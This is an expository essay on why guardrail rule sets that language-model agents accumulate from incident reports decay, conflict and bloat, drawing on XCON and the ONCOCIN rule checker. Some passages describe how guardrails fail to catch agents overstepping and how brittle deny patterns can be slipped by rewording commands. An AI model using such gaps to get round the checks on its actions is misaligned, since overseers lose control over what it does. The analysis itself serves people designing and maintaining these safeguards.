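# How automatically accumulated safety rule sets for language models decay, conflict and bloat

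## What a guardrail rule is and how a growing rule set goes wrong

A guardrail is a layer of software outside a language model that inspects a request, an output or a proposed action and allows or refuses it. Guardrails matter most for agents, which are programs that let a model read private files, call tools, send messages and change records. An agent that emails the wrong file cannot take it back, so the guardrail has to check the action before it happens. Many guardrails use rules that pair a condition with a decision, such as refusing if the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the company. A rule's scope is the set of cases that meet its condition, and a system's rule set is all the rules it holds at one time.

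People have usually written guardrail rules by hand, before launch. In some newer guardrails, a program, usually a language model, writes a new rule whenever someone reports a failure. This is called rule synthesis, and it makes the rule set grow with use. Rules in the set can come to contradict each other, repeat each other or refer to things that no longer exist, so someone has to maintain it.

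### Why some guardrails write their own rules

Nobody can list all the requirements in advance. Some emerge after launch, and *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) names application-specific needs, changes in how people use the agent, and previously unseen attacks. Whether an action is acceptable also depends largely on local context. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coworkers sharing information, which is fine for routine coordination but may be wrong when the information concerns a client's insurance. Even a complete list would become incomplete because, as *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out, the rules stay fixed while developers update the model, add tools and revise prompts.

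The obvious alternative to adding rules is to retrain the guard model, which has been slow. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe the manual routine at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, where a team finds the attack, analysts sort it, annotators label new data, and engineers retrain and redeploy the model. Each threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and the team managed three or four a month. Their automated pipeline cuts the time to between 16 and 24 hours, with about two hours of human effort, so slowness is now a weaker argument against retraining. But each round still needs at least 30 examples of the new threat and generates about 4,000 training samples, whereas a rule can come from a single report, and a person can read and delete it. Ming and colleagues object to rules because an attack in a truly new form matches none of the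 accumulated ones.

### From a reported failure to a rule in force

The update loop starts when a user reports that the agent sent something it should have held back or refused a harmless request. Such reports are scarce and not always right. Kim and colleagues design for users who disagree with each other, blame the wrong cause or pass off a preference as a safety concern.

A program then proposes a rule. In *AIR* (2026), a system for handling agent incidents, the agent describes the risky pattern in its most recent step and turns the description into a condition. One such rule fires when the agent's plan involves copying files from system directories into user folders. Choosing how far to generalise is difficult because a single incident fits a rule about one file and one recipient, a rule about all files and all recipients, and many rules in between.

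A proposed rule must then be accepted, which can mean anything from appending it to a file to putting it through tests and human review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command that drafts entries for its guardrail from a user's recent sessions, and the user accepts or discards the draft as a whole. Human review takes more work as the number of proposals grows. Zhang (2026), in *From Software Factory to Solution Factory*, followed a pipeline of coding agents in which a human had to approve every change to the pipeline's own scripts. The number of proposed changes rose from 0.40 to 1.50 per delivered task over four steps from one project to the next. Zhang also cites an earlier trial in which a second agent made the decision. It accepted 55 of 89 proposed rule edits, and the measured results on held-out work did not improve.

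After acceptance the system applies the rule to later cases. *AIR* checks each new plan against its rules before any tool runs.

None of these steps removes a rule. A process that can add rules but never removes them is an add-only loop, and its rule sets grow quickly. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a team at Microsoft that turned accepted code-review comments into standing rules for its agents. The file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18 in four weeks, and the team rarely removed any. In Zhang's pipeline, agents could add rules but not remove them. Over 20 days, six code repositories accumulated 104 rules, plus 123 copies carried over from one repository to another. The newest repository, three days old, held 46 rules, 45 of them copies.

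Neither of these is strictly a guardrail, because the agent reads the rules itself and no outside layer enforces them. But the loop is the same, and it seems to do its immediate job of preventing repeat errors. Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine errors that had rules against them and saw none return on 74 occasions when one could have, although they had no control group. Zhang found recorded recurrences for 5 of the 104 rules, relying on the agents and the operator to note them. An add-only loop can also produce rules that obstruct harmless work or forbid something that was never going to happen, but neither figure would reveal them, because both count only the return of old failures.

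### Executable rules, plain-language rules and what happens when several apply

An executable rule has a condition that a program can test. Claude Code's permission rules are executable. For example, the pattern `Bash(rm *)` on the deny list blocks shell commands that begin with `rm`, the command for deleting files. A plain-language rule is a sentence that a model reads and applies, such as "do not share client details with people who have no need for them".

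An executable rule gives the same answer every time and takes almost no time to run. Nguyen and colleagues measured about a quarter of a millisecond for a rule with three conditions. But it can check only the fields and patterns its author had available. A plain-language rule can apply to cases that nobody spelled out, but the cases it covers in practice depend on the model, the wording and the rest of the prompt. Some systems combine the two. Nguyen and colleagues use a language model to turn free text into fixed fields and then run executable rules on those fields, so a parsing error can still produce a wrong decision. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a tool that translates plain English into executable policy and looks for conditions that are too loose, too strict or impossible to satisfy.

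Often more than one rule covers a case, so the system needs a way to choose one decision. Under first match, it checks the rules in a fixed order and applies the first one that fits. The order can change the decision. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, according to Anthropic's documentation. Docker's agent configuration has the same three lists but checks them in the order deny, allow, ask. Suppose one rule allows all shell commands and another requires the user's approval before `git push`, which publishes code. Claude Code would ask the user, while Docker's system would approve the push by default.

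A second method is to let refusals override permissions, whatever their order in the list. In Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses for agents, one matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of matching "permit" rules, and Cedar also refuses any request that matches no rule. Claude Code gets the same effect by checking denials first, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

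The third method gives the relevant rules to a model, which makes the decision. Claude Code's auto mode does this with plain-language rules in a fixed order of priority. Hard refusals always stand, but a listed exception or a user's request for exactly that action overrides a soft refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from ordinary work at the company and let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but read too much into something the user had said earlier.

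### Five rules for an email agent

Take an agent that handles a company's email. A guardrail inspects each email before it leaves, and an email that no rule covers goes out. After a year of incident reports the rule set looks like this:

- R1: refuse to send confidential data to recipients outside the company.
- R2: refuse to send confidential attachments to recipients outside the company.
- R3: allow anything addressed to the company's outside auditor.
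- R4: refuse to send to more than 50 recipients with the old bulk-mail tool. (The company has since retired that tool.)
- R5: refuse to send anything to addresses at one particular free-mail provider. (An employee's salary details once went to an address there.)

Each rule made sense to whoever added it.

R2 is redundant, meaning that removing it would change no decision. More exactly, R1 subsumes R2, because R1 is more general and gives the same decision in every case that R2 covers. The only immediate effect of adding R2 is a little more reading time.

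R1 and R3 conflict because they give opposite decisions on a confidential ledger addressed to the auditor. Under first match, whichever rule is listed higher decides whether the ledger is sent. If refusal wins, the ledger isn't sent, and R3 has no effect, since the auditor's ordinary mail would have gone out without it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the outcome would depend on where the administrator had put R1, because R3 overrides it only if it is a soft refusal. The result is either a leak or a stalled audit, and an administrator reading R3 alone could not tell which.

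Aggarwal and Ghalaty found one real conflict among their 18 rules. Rule 1 told the agent to release every disposable resource after use, while Rule 8 told it never to release one kind of network connection that the framework manages itself. A code review revealed the conflict, and the team narrowed Rule 1. They describe the repair as easy because the question was factual, and one of the two behaviours was correct for that framework. The conflict between R1 and R3 is harder to resolve because whether the auditor may see confidential data is a matter of company policy, which testing cannot settle.

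Suppose the company decides that the auditor may receive the figures, and an administrator does what the Microsoft team did and adds "except the auditor" to R1. If refusal wins when the rules conflict, the auditor receives figures pasted into the body of an email, but R2 still blocks the same figures in an attached spreadsheet. The administrator opens R1, sees the exception, and has no reason to suspect R2, which never made a difference before. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described this problem in 1982 in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, for systems in which the first successful rule decides. In those systems, redundancy causes trouble only when someone revises or deletes one of the two rules and leaves the other alone. They noted that in systems that add up scores from several rules, the harm is immediate because the same evidence counts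 twice.

Duplicate rules cause worse problems when they grant permissions. If R3 overrides R1 and the rule set also contains a reworded copy of R3, deleting R3 when the company changes auditors isn't enough. Confidential mail keeps going to the former auditor because the copy still permits it.

Merging the duplicates removes the trap if the right rule is kept. *AgentGuard* (2026), a system that derives rules from failed runs of coding agents, lets a general rule absorb a specific one only if the general rule covers the same cases without restricting more legitimate behaviour. The merged rule keeps any exceptions the specific rule had. Aggarwal and Ghalaty state the opposite policy, that where two rules overlap, the more specific one subsumes the general one. Taken literally, that would keep R2 and drop R1, which would let confidential text in the body of an email leave the company.

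R4 is stale, meaning that it was right when someone wrote it but is useless now because its surroundings changed. It can never fire because the tool it names no longer exists, and no limit applies to the replacement tool. Yet anyone skimming the list would conclude that mass mailings are under control. Software does not always catch stale rules. Claude Code warns at startup about a deny rule that names an unknown tool, but it exempts the names of tools that Anthropic has removed. Other stale rules do active damage, as R3 would if it stayed in force after the change of auditors. There is little direct measurement of how common stale rules are. The nearest figure comes from a six-week record of 118 coding-agent failures that Zhang summarises, in which out-of-date documentation was the largest class.

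R5 is brittle because it matches a surface detail of the incident, the provider's name, instead of the actual problem, which was salary data going to a private address. It doesn't stop the same leak to another free-mail provider, and it blocks replies to customers who use the named one. Executable rules are prone to this because they match text. The Claude Code documentation describes a rule meant to restrict the download command `curl` to addresses on GitHub. The pattern fails to match if the agent writes `https` instead of `http` or puts an option before the address.

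R5 also illustrates regression, a decision that was correct before an update and is wrong after it. The customer's replies went out until someone added the rule.

A gap is a case that needs a decision but that no rule covers. For example, the agent can send calendar invitations with notes and files attached, but the guardrail inspects only email. The effect of a gap depends on the default. Here, actions that no rule covers are allowed, so the confidential file leaves in a meeting invitation. Cedar denies such actions by default, so the agent could not invite anyone until somebody wrote a permit. Nguyen and colleagues can instead pass uncovered cases to a language model for judgment.

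A wrong refusal is usually less harmful than a wrong approval, though it still slows the agent down. In Claude Code's auto mode, a blocked agent gets the reason and tries another way, so one false alarm leads to a retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and calls a human. An agent working through a list of customers at the provider R5 blocks would quickly reach that limit.

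### Two ways of looking for faults

Verification checks the rules for faults of form and logic without running them on real cases. Validation checks the system's decisions against cases with known answers. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) repeats an older description of verification as "building the system right" and validation as "building the right system".

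Verification and validation catch different faults. Given the five rules and a list of current tools, a verification program can detect that R2 lies inside R1, that R1 and R3 overlap with opposite decisions, and that R4 names a tool that does not exist. It cannot determine whether R1 or R3 should prevail, and R5 passes every check because its logic is sound. Validation can expose R5, but only if the test emails include a harmless one to that provider. It will never expose R2, because R2 changes no decision. Suwa and colleagues doubted that even hundreds of test runs could guarantee a fully corrected rule set.

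Plain-language rules are much harder to verify, because no program can compute where two sentences overlap. Nguyen and colleagues note that a contradiction between two such rules may stay hidden until a model has to apply both. Claude Code includes a command that has a model review a user's custom rules and flag ambiguous or redundant ones. This review is useful, but it can't prove anything about the rules because it is only the model's opinion.

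The work of checking rules also grows faster than the rule set, because conflicts and redundancies arise between rules and a full check has to compare at least every pair. Five rules make 10 pairs, 18 make 153, and the 46 rules in Zhang's three-day-old repository make 1,035. If rules are only ever added, Kim and colleagues expect the set to fill up with overlapping rules and depend more and more on the order in which reports arrived. Their system therefore rebuilds its rules from all the reports at each update.

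### The earlier record: expert systems

Programmers met similar problems with expert systems, which are programs that reach an expert's conclusions by applying many if-then rules. From about 1980, companies and hospitals built them to configure computers, plan chemotherapy and advise on taxes. Their rule sets grew over years of use as experts found wrong answers and added corrections. The terms conflict, redundancy, subsumption and missing rules come largely from that work, as do some of the few long-run measurements of how much upkeep rule sets need. In XCON, which configured computer orders, about half the rules changed each year. No guardrail that writes its own rules has yet run long enough for anyone to measure a comparable rate.

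The comparison with expert systems has limits. Human specialists wrote expert-system rules slowly and in a strict notation, whereas a language model can write a rule in seconds and may word it loosely. Hostile users also search for gaps in a guardrail's rules, which nobody did to a chemotherapy adviser. O'Keefe and O'Leary stress that an expert system is a model of human knowledge as well as a piece of software, so its rules can be wrong about medicine or computers. A guardrail's rules mostly record what an organisation permits, which can change overnight. The older evidence is therefore strongest on the logic of large rule sets and the work of maintaining them. It probably understates the problems caused by speed, loose wording and hostile users.

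## XCON, a configuration program in which about half the rules changed each year

In the late 1970s Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, let customers choose nearly every part of a machine, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 computer included about 90 of some 420 available components, and someone had to work out which cables or cabinets the customer had forgotten and where each part would go. DEC had tried several times to automate the job with conventional programs and failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began writing an expert system for it, first called R1 and later XCON. DEC's factories used it from January 1980.

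XCON's rule set grew for years in daily use while factory staff reported the program's mistakes, much as a guardrail system collects users' reports of an agent's mistakes. DEC and its academic partners published rule counts as it grew, which few other projects did.

### How the program applied its rules

XCON had a set of if-then rules, a database describing each component, and a working memory that held the order and the configuration built so far. McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), translates one of the rules into English. Its name is PUT-UB-MODULE-6, and it concerns Unibus modules, which are circuit boards for attaching peripherals, and backplanes, which are the slotted frames that hold them. Simplified, it reads:

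If
- the current subtask is putting Unibus modules into backplanes,
- the program has already picked the next module to place,
- that module connects terminals and has no panel space yet,
- a backplane of the right type has enough free slots for it, and
- working memory holds the backplane's position and the load on it,

then start the subtask of checking for panel space.

In each cycle, an interpreter compared every rule's conditions with working memory, picked one rule whose conditions all held, and fired it, meaning that it carried out the rule's action. The action changed working memory, so different rules matched on the next cycle. Often several rules matched and it made no difference which one fired. But if one rule matched all the facts that another did and more, the interpreter chose the more specific rule, on the assumption that it suited the situation better. *R1* (McDermott, 1980),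 a short conference paper, reports that orders in a 50-order test took an average of 1,056 firings.

### From 250 rules to 6,200

| Date | Rules | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 (demonstration) | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| Spring 1980 (after a rewrite) | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | Bachant and McDermott |
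| About 1983 | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | Bachant and McDermott |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The two counts from Judith Bachant of DEC and McDermott come from their 1984 retrospective, as summarised in KubeDojo's online history, *The Rule-Based Fortune*. The 2,500 figure comes from *R1 And Beyond*, an account by DEC engineer Polit that began as a 1983 conference talk. The last count comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

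The first 250 rules took three person-months to write and could configure simple orders. McDermott then showed the program's output to DEC's experts and wrote rules to fix whatever they found wrong. One mistake usually led to several rules, because the expert who spotted it would also mention related cases. The rule set tripled in five months, which surprised him. Handling special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

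The fall to 500 shows how much of this growth was unnecessary. In early 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote XCON in OPS5, a newer version of its rule language. They could have translated the old rules in a few weeks, but they spent four person-months because the additions had left redundant rules, groups of narrow rules where one general rule would do, and roundabout ways of doing easy things. Cleaning these up removed about 150 rules, a fifth of the total. The team also removed 100 rules that tested whether a subtask was finished, a check that turned out to be unnecessary, and 50 that OPS5 made superfluous. They added about 50 rules for new abilities and for work that ordinary program code had done before. The clutter had built up in about a year, in a rule set written largely by one person who knew it well.

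By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or some 60 a week. This figure doesn't separate new rules from edits to old ones. Some rules may have changed repeatedly and others never, so the whole set didn't necessarily turn over every two years. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, cite a similar DEC estimate of 40–50%, but for "product knowledge", which could include more than rules. Their estimate comes from a 1988 publication by Bachant, who also co-wrote the 1987 paper with Soloway, so the two figures are hardly independent.

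### Wider tasks, corrections and new products

McDermott broke down by cause the growth of XCON from June to December 1980, when it gained about 350 rules. Some 250 of them gave it new abilities that people wanted, rather than correcting faults in the old rules. About 50 of these let XCON configure incomplete orders a second time without adding the missing parts. DEC had wanted the parts added, but a factory manager complained because the plant assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. XCON's diagrams were therefore no use for assembling the fifth of orders that were incomplete. Another 100 rules handled customers' special requirements, and 100 more planned the floor layout.

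The other 100 or so rules were corrections. XCON had done well in its formal test in late 1979, when six experts checked 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. People at DEC expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon afterwards. Instead, from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott attributed this to XCON having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

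An engineer investigated each of those reports and found five causes of roughly equal frequency: a wrong component description, a wrong rule, a missing rule, bad input, and a misunderstanding by the person reporting. Only about two reports in five called for a change to the rules. A guardrail that writes a rule for every report skips this investigation, so about three in five of its rules would have been unnecessary here.

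New products were the third cause. Polit describes continual updates to accommodate new options, and DEC extended XCON from one VAX model to the whole range and then to its older PDP-11 line. Many of these changes belonged in the component database, which grew from 420 descriptions in 1979 to about 5,500 by November 1983, according to KubeDojo. New machines also needed new rules, because they differed in which components could go where. KubeDojo's summary suggests that faulty rules became rarer over time, while product changes and missing descriptions kept causing problems.

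AT&T's experience suggests that the pace of change came from the products and would have been much the same without rules. Wright and colleagues built a configuration program for telephone equipment in a language that describes products as structured classes and uses rules only where those descriptions are not enough. Some of AT&T's products still changed at close to 40–50% a year. The engineers also could not choose when to update the program, since a configuration program that cannot handle a new product is useless for selling it. The format of the knowledge does affect how much work each change takes, and changes to XCON came to take more work over time.

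### Why edits became harder while the output stayed good

At first, XCON was easy to change. In *R1*, a technical report from April 1980, McDermott called refining and extending such a system "quite easy". When an expert found a mistake, he looked for the rule responsible, asked what was wrong with its conditions, and modified it or split it in two. (Ripple-down rules, a later method, leave the old rule alone and attach an exception.) Even adding new abilities in late 1980 required almost no changes to existing rules. But by 1987, Soloway and colleagues found XCON increasingly hard to change, although its performance was satisfactory.

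PUT-UB-MODULE-6 shows part of the difficulty. Its first two conditions concern timing rather than hardware. They make sure that the rule fires after one piece of work and before another. Of the 480 configuration rules that McDermott drew from the experts, 96 existed to start a subtask. The program's order of work was therefore spread across the conditions of many rules, and maintainers had to piece it together from them.

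The interpreter fired specific rules before general ones, which hid more of the order in which rules ran. Adding a narrow rule could stop an unchanged broad rule from firing. The first version of XCON relied on this ordering to test whether a subtask was finished. The rules for these tests had such general conditions that they fired only after every other applicable rule in the subtask. This worked, but a maintainer could not have seen it by reading any one of those rules.

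Rules also affected each other indirectly, by changing working memory that other rules reacted to, rather than by calling one another. On average, three different rules could fire immediately before any given rule and three immediately after it, so an edit could alter what happened many steps later. The rules for customers' special requirements were designed to change working memory and then let the ordinary rules continue, so the ordinary rules did not need editing. But this also meant that an ordinary rule could behave unexpectedly because of a rule written for another purpose.

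Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, write that a major problem with large rule-based systems is that nobody specifies a rule's function well, so others struggle to understand or modify it. McDermott expected piecemeal additions to leave a "convoluted" rule set that human maintainers would find harder to follow. At DEC, the product knowledge became too complex for one person to maintain. This doesn't prove that particular XCON rules made sense only to their authors, but a maintainer who did not know why someone had added a condition would have had little reason to risk deleting it.

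These problems took up maintainers' time but didn't make the configurations wrong, so the factory would not have noticed them. The interpreter didn't slow down much either, because an efficient matching algorithm kept its time per cycle almost independent of the number of rules. Time per edit would have shown DEC that the rule set was getting harder to maintain, but accuracy and speed might not have.

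### RIME

DEC responded with a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit", and began rewriting XCON in it. In RIME, programmers grouped rules by subtask and stated each rule's role in that subtask, such as proposing a next step, ruling one out or carrying one out. In the older language, maintainers had to infer both the subtask and the role from a rule's conditions. For a rule like PUT-UB-MODULE-6, the program's structure would show its place in the sequence, and the conditions could deal mostly with hardware. Wright and colleagues write that dividing the rules into modules in this period also let maintainers specialise in one part of the product range.

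With this kind of structure, a maintainer knows where to look. It doesn't reduce the number of changes, because new products still arrive, and it doesn't find contradictions. Other researchers were building automatic checkers for those.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen assessed whether the new version would be easier to maintain when DEC was still writing it. They could judge RIME's potential, but not measure how long edits took after several years of growth, which is when the old XCON had become difficult. Bachant had also worked on RIME, so the assessment was not independent.

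It is also hard to separate RIME's effect from the benefit that any careful rewrite tends to bring. The 1980 rewrite removed a fifth of the rules, mostly through tidying up, and only about 50 rules went because of the new language. If XCON-in-RIME turned out easier to change, the reason might have been RIME's structure, or it might have been that programmers went through thousands of old rules and discarded what they no longer needed. A convincing test would have given the same product changes to comparable maintainers working on the old version, a tidied copy in the old language, and the RIME version, then repeated the exercise some years later.

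### What the upkeep cost, and whether it was worth it

XCON took much less work to build than to maintain. In less than a person-year, it was good enough for DEC to use in place of its human experts. By December 1980, DEC had 12 people working on it: a manager, five programmers for the rules, three people collecting component data, and three working on how the rest of the company used the program. The programmers each needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5. Polit says that the group took about a year to take over maintenance, with much help from Carnegie Mellon, and that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. XCON's maintainers had no time to also maintain a related program for sales staff when it arrived. DEC later set up a training scheme with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

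The savings are less certain. Course notes from the University of Auckland say that XCON cost many millions of dollars and that DEC claimed it saved about $40 million a year. A lecture page from Middlesex University, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, puts the savings at $25 million a year and says XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. Neither source explains how the savings were calculated or whether maintenance costs were subtracted.

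People have drawn opposite lessons from this history. One is that large rule sets can't be maintained. The evidence for this is that the program was getting harder to change even with trained, full-time staff, and DEC thought the problem serious enough to create a new language and start again. AT&T's engineers, looking back in 1993, said the most serious drawback to emerge after deployment was the effort of keeping the rules current and consistent. They chose a different format for their own program.

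XCON was also successful enough to justify its upkeep. DEC depended on it for years and kept investing in it rather than return to configuring orders by hand. In 1989, Barker and O'Connor looked back on a decade of building such systems in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*.

The second reading fits the evidence better. XCON's maintainers changed about half of its 6,200 rules in a year while the output stayed satisfactory, so they could clearly maintain the set. But they had a permanent staff, someone to investigate each complaint, and at least two rewrites of the whole set. An add-only loop has none of these. XCON is also a single case, and successes are more likely than failures to leave a long record. As late as 1987, *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) described its system as one of very few rule-based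 expert systems ever to enter operation.

### Which causes of change apply to guardrails

An agent's guardrail rules need to change for much the same three reasons. New tools and revised policies require new rules, as new products did at DEC, and the guardrail's maintainers have no more control over their timing than DEC's had. Incident reports lead to corrections. The agent also gains new powers, as when the email agent described earlier starts sending calendar invitations that its rules do not cover. If the rules are written in plain language, replacing the model that reads them can also change their effect without any edit to the text.

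The difficulty of editing rules carries over less completely to guardrails. XCON fired rules about a thousand times to configure an order, and each firing depended on the ones before. Many guardrail rules apply directly to a single action, so long chains of side effects should be rarer. Overlapping rules can still interfere with each other, as R1 and R2 did in the email example.

Outdated rules may be harder to notice in guardrails than in XCON. A technician assembling a machine had a good chance of discovering that XCON had left out a part, but if an old rule lets an agent email confidential data to a former auditor, the email still arrives and possibly no one complains.

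McDermott kept XCON's facts about components in a database, so a new disk drive often needed only a new entry. A guardrail could likewise keep its approved recipients and current tools in lists that its rules refer to. If the auditor were replaced, changing one entry would then update every rule that uses the list, including any forgotten duplicates.

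## The ONCOCIN rule checker and later tools for finding faulty rules

ONCOCIN was an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic about patients on experimental treatments. Each treatment had a protocol that set out which drugs to give at each visit, when to run laboratory tests and when to change the doses. Doctors had to follow the protocols so that researchers could compare treatments. While the team was still turning the protocols into rules, Suwa and colleagues wrote a program that searched the rules for contradictions, duplicates and gaps. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, call it the first known program of this kind.

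Before the ONCOCIN checker, people mostly found faulty rules by running cases. MYCIN, an earlier Stanford system for infectious diseases, had a companion tool that let an expert who disagreed with a diagnosis trace it back to the responsible rules and edit them. Guardrail systems that generate rules from incident reports work in much the same way, since no rule is added or changed until someone notices a wrong decision. The ONCOCIN team wanted to find faults earlier, because a new expert system often can't run even a simple case until most of its rules are in place. Their checker examined the rules without running them, so it could work on an incomplete set.

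### How the checker worked

Each ONCOCIN rule sets the value of one field, such as a dose, and has a context, the list of drugs or drug combinations it applies to. Rule 75, for example, sets the dose for any drug in the MOPP or PAVe combinations. If the patient is starting the first treatment cycle after an aborted one, and blood counts do not warrant a reduced dose, the rule sets the dose at 75% of the previous dose.

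The checker took four steps:

1. Group the rules that set the same field in the same context. Rules in different groups can't directly contradict each other, so the program can check each group separately.
2. Find every field that the conditions in the group mention.
3. List every combination of values of those fields, with the rules that apply to each combination and the values they give.
4. Mark a conflict where two rules give different values for the same combination, a redundancy where they give the same value, and a gap where no rule applies.

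The program could check the whole rule set or only the groups affected by a recent edit. In the published example, someone had just added one rule and deleted another, and used the second option to find out whether this had caused any errors.

### The cytoxan table

The example has seven rules that set the dose of the drug cytoxan in a combination called CVP. Their conditions use three fields: whether the patient's blood counts allow a full dose, the number of the chemotherapy cycle, and the number of cycles since significant radiation treatment. The only cycle number any rule mentions is 1, so the program needs just two values, "1" and "other", for each of the last two fields, which makes eight combinations across all three.

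| | Counts allow full dose | Chemotherapy cycle | Cycles since radiation | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 80, and 76 as default | – |
| C2 | no | 1 | 1 | 667 and 67 | redundancy |
| C3 | yes | 1 | other | 76 as default | – |
| C4 | no | 1 | other | none | gap |
| C5 | yes | other | 1 | 82, and 76 as default | – |
| C6 | no | other | 1 | 600 and 69 | conflict |
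| C7 | yes | other | other | 76 as default | – |
| C8 | no | other | other | none | gap |

In C1, rule 80 sets the dose at 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface, and rule 76 sets it at the previous dose plus 50. The two rules don't conflict, because rule 76 is a default. ONCOCIN tries its ordinary rules first, stops when one succeeds, and tries the defaults only if none has, so in C1 it stops at rule 80 and never reaches rule 76. The checker had to take this order into account to avoid reporting false conflicts in both C1 and C5.

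Rules 667 and 67 are redundant because both apply to C2 and give the same dose, 250 milligrams with a reduction for low blood counts.

Rules 600 and 69 conflict. Both are ordinary rules and both apply to C6, but only rule 69 reduces the dose for low counts, so the patient's dose depends on which rule ONCOCIN tries first. Rule 600 is probably the faulty one, since it gives patients with low counts the same dose that rule 82 gives patients with normal counts in C5. The rule checker only listed the pair, and an expert had to choose between them.

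No rule covers C4 or C8. These are a single gap, because both describe a patient who has low counts and is not in the first cycle after radiation, and the chemotherapy cycle number makes no difference. For C4, the program wrote out the missing rule in English and left the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

The table showed the gaps only because rule 76 is limited to patients with normal blood counts. Without that condition, the rule would have covered C4 and C8 too, so the table would have shown no gaps, and patients with low counts would have had their dose raised by 50 milligrams. A guardrail that allows every action its rules don't mention has the same problem, because its default decides every case and a search for undecided cases finds nothing.

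### Which findings are certain to be errors

Suwa and colleagues held that conflict is certainly an error, but redundancy and subsumption may not be. ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds, so a duplicate rule, like R2 in the email example, is harmless until someone edits the rules.

MYCIN and related systems instead added up evidence from several rules. Two positive scores x and y combined to x + y(1 − x). If one rule supports a diagnosis with a score of 0.6 and someone enters the same rule twice, the total becomes 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84, although there is no new evidence. A guardrail that adds up risk scores and refuses above a threshold would have the same problem, and each duplicate would make it stricter. But an expert may have written a narrower rule on purpose, to add a little weight when an extra symptom is present, and a checker can't distinguish that from an accidental redundancy.

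Gaps can also be false alarms. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the paper, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe give the examples of pregnant men and alcoholic infants, for whom nobody needs a rule. They therefore wanted the checker to present its findings as possible errors, ask the expert why an apparent error was acceptable, and use the answer in later checks.

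In one useful false alarm, the program proposed a rule for a combination that made no sense. When the team discussed why, they realised that several yes/no fields were really different values of a single field.

The team didn't publish a count of the faults it found, but it reported that the checker had turned up missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Conflicts and redundancies usually arose because a rule had the wrong context and so was put in the wrong table. The equivalent for a guardrail would be a rule about one tool accidentally applied to another. Both the doctors and the programmers found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules.

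### Four anomalies in logical form

By the early 1990s there were several checkers, and their authors used words like "redundant" and "conflicting" in different senses. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, set out common definitions in logic. They write a rule as L1 ∧ L2 → M, which means "if L1 and L2 are both true, conclude M", and ¬M means "not M". An input is any set of facts that a user could supply, apart from combinations that an expert has declared impossible. They define four anomalies:

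- Redundancy: the system reaches the same final conclusions with or without a certain rule, whatever the input. If the set contains L1 → M, then L1 ∧ L2 → M is redundant.
- Ambivalence, their word for conflict: some input leads to conclusions that can't all be true. L1 → M and L2 → ¬M are ambivalent if L1 and L2 can be true together.
- Circularity: a chain of rules leads back to its own start, as in L1 → L2 and L2 → L1.
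- Deficiency, their word for a gap: some input leads to no final conclusion. If a size can be small, medium or large and the only rules are for small and large, medium is missing.

Redundancy in this sense includes rules that can never fire, such as R4 in the email example, which limits a retired bulk-mail tool.

Preece and colleagues call these anomalies rather than errors because each one is a symptom that can have several causes. Suppose a rule set contains L1 ∧ L2 → M and L1 → M. If both rules are correct, the second makes the first unnecessary, and the first can be deleted. But whoever wrote the second rule may have forgotten a condition and meant L1 ∧ L3 → M. Deleting the first rule would then remove a correct rule, keep one that is too broad, and erase the only sign of the mistake. A guardrail that automatically merges overlapping rules runs this risk with every merge.

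### Faults that involve a chain of rules

Lockheed built CHECK for its own expert systems a few years after the ONCOCIN checker. For every pair of rules, CHECK compared their conditions, their conclusions, and the conclusion of one rule with the conditions of the other. The last comparison showed which rules feed into which, so the program could find loops. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) also lists dead ends, where a condition can never become true, and conclusions that lead nowhere.

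CHECK was weaker than its predecessor in one respect, because it reported a conflict only if two rules had identical conditions. In the email example, R1 forbids sending confidential data to outsiders and R3 allows sending anything to the auditor. CHECK would have missed this conflict because the rules' conditions differ, while a table like ONCOCIN's would have listed both rules for a confidential email to the auditor.

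Both programs missed faults that arise only when one rule's conclusion triggers another. A real example comes from DISPLAN, a system for planning patients' care in Britain's health service. Slightly simplified, it contained these three rules:

- A: if the patient is lucid, the assessment of mental state is irrelevant.
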